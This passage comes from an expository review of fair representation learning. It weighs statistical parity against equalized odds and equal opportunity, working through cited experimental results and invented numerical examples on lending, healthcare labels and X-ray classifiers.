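The other results support the argument less well. The equalized odds gap rose in four of the seven tasks and fell in the other three. The gap also depends on the cut-off that turns scores into decisions. The table uses cut-offs tuned on validation data, but with a fixed cut-off of 0.5, overall alignment increased the gap only on the Dutch data and reduced it on the other four tabular datasets. Parikh and colleagues explain that on three of those four, the aligned classifier selects very few people at this cut-off, which shrinks every gap. They say the gap on the crime data rises at both cut-offs, but their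 figures show it falling from 27 to 19 points at 0.5.

The X-ray results suggest that partial removal can help. The ordinary classifier's parity gap for edema was 15 points, but the base rates differed by only 10. Under equalized odds the parity gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates, so this classifier exaggerated the difference between the sexes. The equalized odds gap fell from 10 to 2 points with a medium weight on overall alignment, but rose to 5 with the heaviest weight. The results for enlarged hearts followed the same pattern. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping only as much information about A as is needed for accurate and fair prediction.

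Aligning the groups for each Y looks even better in the table, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper's results are inconsistent. For Adult, the average equalized odds gap is 8 points, but the gaps in the paper's list of individual runs range from 41 to 48. The listed gaps for the Dutch, Taiwanese and COMPAS data are also larger than the averages. The listed runs may have used a different setting of the method.

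### Does the objection apply without labels?

The mathematical argument does. It concerns the distribution of Z and doesn't depend on how anyone trained the encoder.

The numbers don't apply in the same way to an encoder trained without Y, because Parikh and colleagues studied supervised prediction and used Y to choose the cut-offs. Such an encoder may discard much of the information that predicts Y, and a rule that hardly predicts Y has similar error rates in both groups. This may partly explain why the true positive rates differed so little in Shen and colleagues' label-free test.

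Parikh and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on the edema task, training each of 51 configurations once. Some resemble the methods in earlier sections. A probe for sex scored 0.96 on the ordinary representation, 0.81 to 0.89 after plain PCA and 0.96 after LEACE. A variational model with an MMD penalty reduced the score to between 0.50 and 0.54, with an edema AUC of about 0.80 instead of 0.84. But the probe could recover sex when given the mean of a person's code distribution or several random codes for that person. A data owner who relies on random codes should therefore release only one per person.

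Parikh and colleagues conclude from the supervised results that there is no reason to prefer overall independence to independence given Y. This conclusion holds only if Y exists and reliably records the outcome. They allow overall alignment when base rates are nearly equal, or in some settings where labels are missing.

### The case for parity

Recorded labels can reflect discrimination. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a model that predicts patients' health care spending from the previous year's costs and was biased against African-Americans, who had been spending less on health services than white patients. They also describe a tool for screening reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, in the United States, where people call the abuse hotline about non-white families much more often than about white ones. Reported families then face more scrutiny and requirements, so they are more likely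 to fall short of those requirements and seem to confirm the prediction. A very high interest rate can likewise cause the default that the lender predicted.

An invented example shows how such labels distort the comparison between criteria. Two groups of 1,000 patients each include 300 who need extra care. The hospital uses high past spending as its label Y, which marks all 300 in the first group but only 200 of the 300 in the second. A programme that enrols exactly the marked patients makes no errors when judged against Y, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it misses 100 patients in the second group who need care, and the only sign of this is the parity gap of 10 percentage points.

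Now suppose the hospital enrols those 100 as well. Parity holds and everyone who needs care gets it. But according to the records, 100 of the 800 unmarked patients in the second group are false positives, a rate of 12.5 percent compared with zero in the first group. This correction would count as a new bias under the measure that Parikh and colleagues use, and as an error forced by parity under Zhao and Gordon's theorem. Both descriptions would be correct if the second group really needed less care. The spending records look the same whether it does or not, so the hospital needs other evidence, such as medical tests, to find out.

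Parity also limits what a hostile user can do. Dwork and colleagues imagine a lender that shows one loan offer to people with good credit and a worse one to everybody else. In a population with a minority of 100 and a majority of 900, the worse offer goes to 90 people from each group. A lender that dislikes the minority can replace this offer with an insulting message, which drives away 90 percent of the minority but only 10 percent of the majority. If the data owner had sorted people under parity, each category would contain the same share of the minority as of the majority, and the lender couldn't drive away most of the minority this way without losing most of the majority too.

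Some official tests, including the US four-fifths rule and the Dutch framework for profiling described earlier, compare selection rates. If Z is nearly independent of the protected attribute, decisions based on it are guaranteed to pass the four-fifths rule only when the user selects enough people. If the total variation distance between the groups is ε and the higher selection rate is q, the lower rate is at least q − ε. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is then at least 1 − ε/q, which reaches 80 percent when q is at least 5ε. If ε is 5 percentage points, every selection rule that accepts at least 25 percent of the favoured group passes, but one that accepts 10 percent of that group might accept only 5 percent of the other and fail.

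A data owner who doesn't know the later task has a simpler reason to choose parity, since its guarantee doesn't depend on Y. Despite their three examples, Dwork and colleagues also propose a way to keep parity while ruling out some of the abuses. They match each minority member with similar majority members so that the matches cover the majority evenly, then give each minority member the average treatment of their matches. This gives approximate parity and treats similar people within each group similarly, so a firm cannot deliberately pick the weakest members of the minority. But the method needs the same similarity measure as their original scheme, and the decision maker has to know A.

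### Conditioning on the label

Olfat and Aswani suggest that parity may be the wrong choice when A and Y are strongly correlated. Their remedy is to compare only people with the same label. For a classifier h, the condition becomes

$$\lvert P(h(Z) \le c \mid A = 1, Y = y) - P(h(Z) \le c \mid A = 0, Y = y) \rvert \le \Delta(h)$$

for every cut-off c. Requiring this at y = 1 gives approximate equal opportunity, and requiring it at both values of y gives approximate equalized odds.

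Kleindessner and colleagues turn their fair PCA into an equal-opportunity method by fitting it only on people with Y = 1. The procedure is otherwise unchanged. The direction to remove becomes

$$f_{Y=1} = E[X \mid A = 1, Y = 1] - E[X \mid A = 0, Y = 1],$$

and the algorithm maximizes the variance among people with Y = 1. The user then applies the projection to everyone, including new people whose Y is unknown. For equalized odds, one could also remove the corresponding difference among people with Y = 0.

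Conditioning on the outcome can preserve information that parity would remove. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would repay a loan. One feature predicts repayment equally well in both groups, and its mean is two standard deviations higher for people who would repay than for those who would not. No other feature differs between the groups. The overall group means then differ only along the predictive feature, so parity fair PCA discards it. Among people who would repay, the groups have the same mean, so the equal-opportunity version removes nothing. A bank that sets its cut-off halfway between the means for repayers and defaulters approves 84 percent of repayers and 16 percent of defaulters in each group. It therefore approves 57 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second, a parity gap of about 20 points.

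Kleindessner and colleagues tested their version on the Adult data and on a bank's marketing records, using 5,000 people for training and 5,000 for testing. It achieved combinations of accuracy and equal-opportunity gap similar to those of the reductions approach. But the projection removed only one dimension, so the test shows little about compression. With few components, the method could discard useful directions, because a feature that separates repayers from defaulters may vary little among repayers.

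The method also shares the original's weakness of equalizing only means. Parikh and colleagues tried a comparable constraint on the Dutch data, penalizing differences between the groups' average scores among people with the same Y. The differences fell from 4.1 and 2.8 points to zero, but the equalized odds gap was between 5 and 8 points, compared with 5.5 without the penalty, because the groups' score distributions still differed in shape.

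Matching the full distributions for each Y causes another problem when the label is coarse. Suppose 60 percent of men with a disease have a severe form, but 30 percent of women do. If Z must have the same distribution among sick men and sick women, it cannot correctly separate severe cases from mild ones in both groups. A doctor who relied on Z would treat some mild cases as severe or some severe cases as mild.

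Alignment for each Y works better than overall alignment when base rates change. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly different ones. With overall alignment, the parity gap rose from 2 to 19 points. With alignment for each Y, the equalized odds gap fell from 5 points to 3. The guarantee still holds as long as the distribution of features among people with the same A and Y doesn't change.

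All these versions require the labels Y for the training data, although the label-free methods were meant to work without them, and each representation can be used for only one task.

Olfat and Aswani describe equalized odds in lending as equal treatment of applicants with similar credit scores. Because a credit score is a prediction rather than an outcome, their example is actually parity within each band of scores. This is a possible compromise, since a data owner can enforce it without knowing who repaid. But it relies entirely on the scores, so if they underrate one group, the lending decisions will underrate that group as well.

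The choice between statistical parity and equal opportunity therefore depends partly on the available data. The insurer has no labels, so it can enforce parity but not equal opportunity. A bank with repayment records can enforce either, but it has to judge whether those records reflect its customers' reliability or the terms on which it lent to them.
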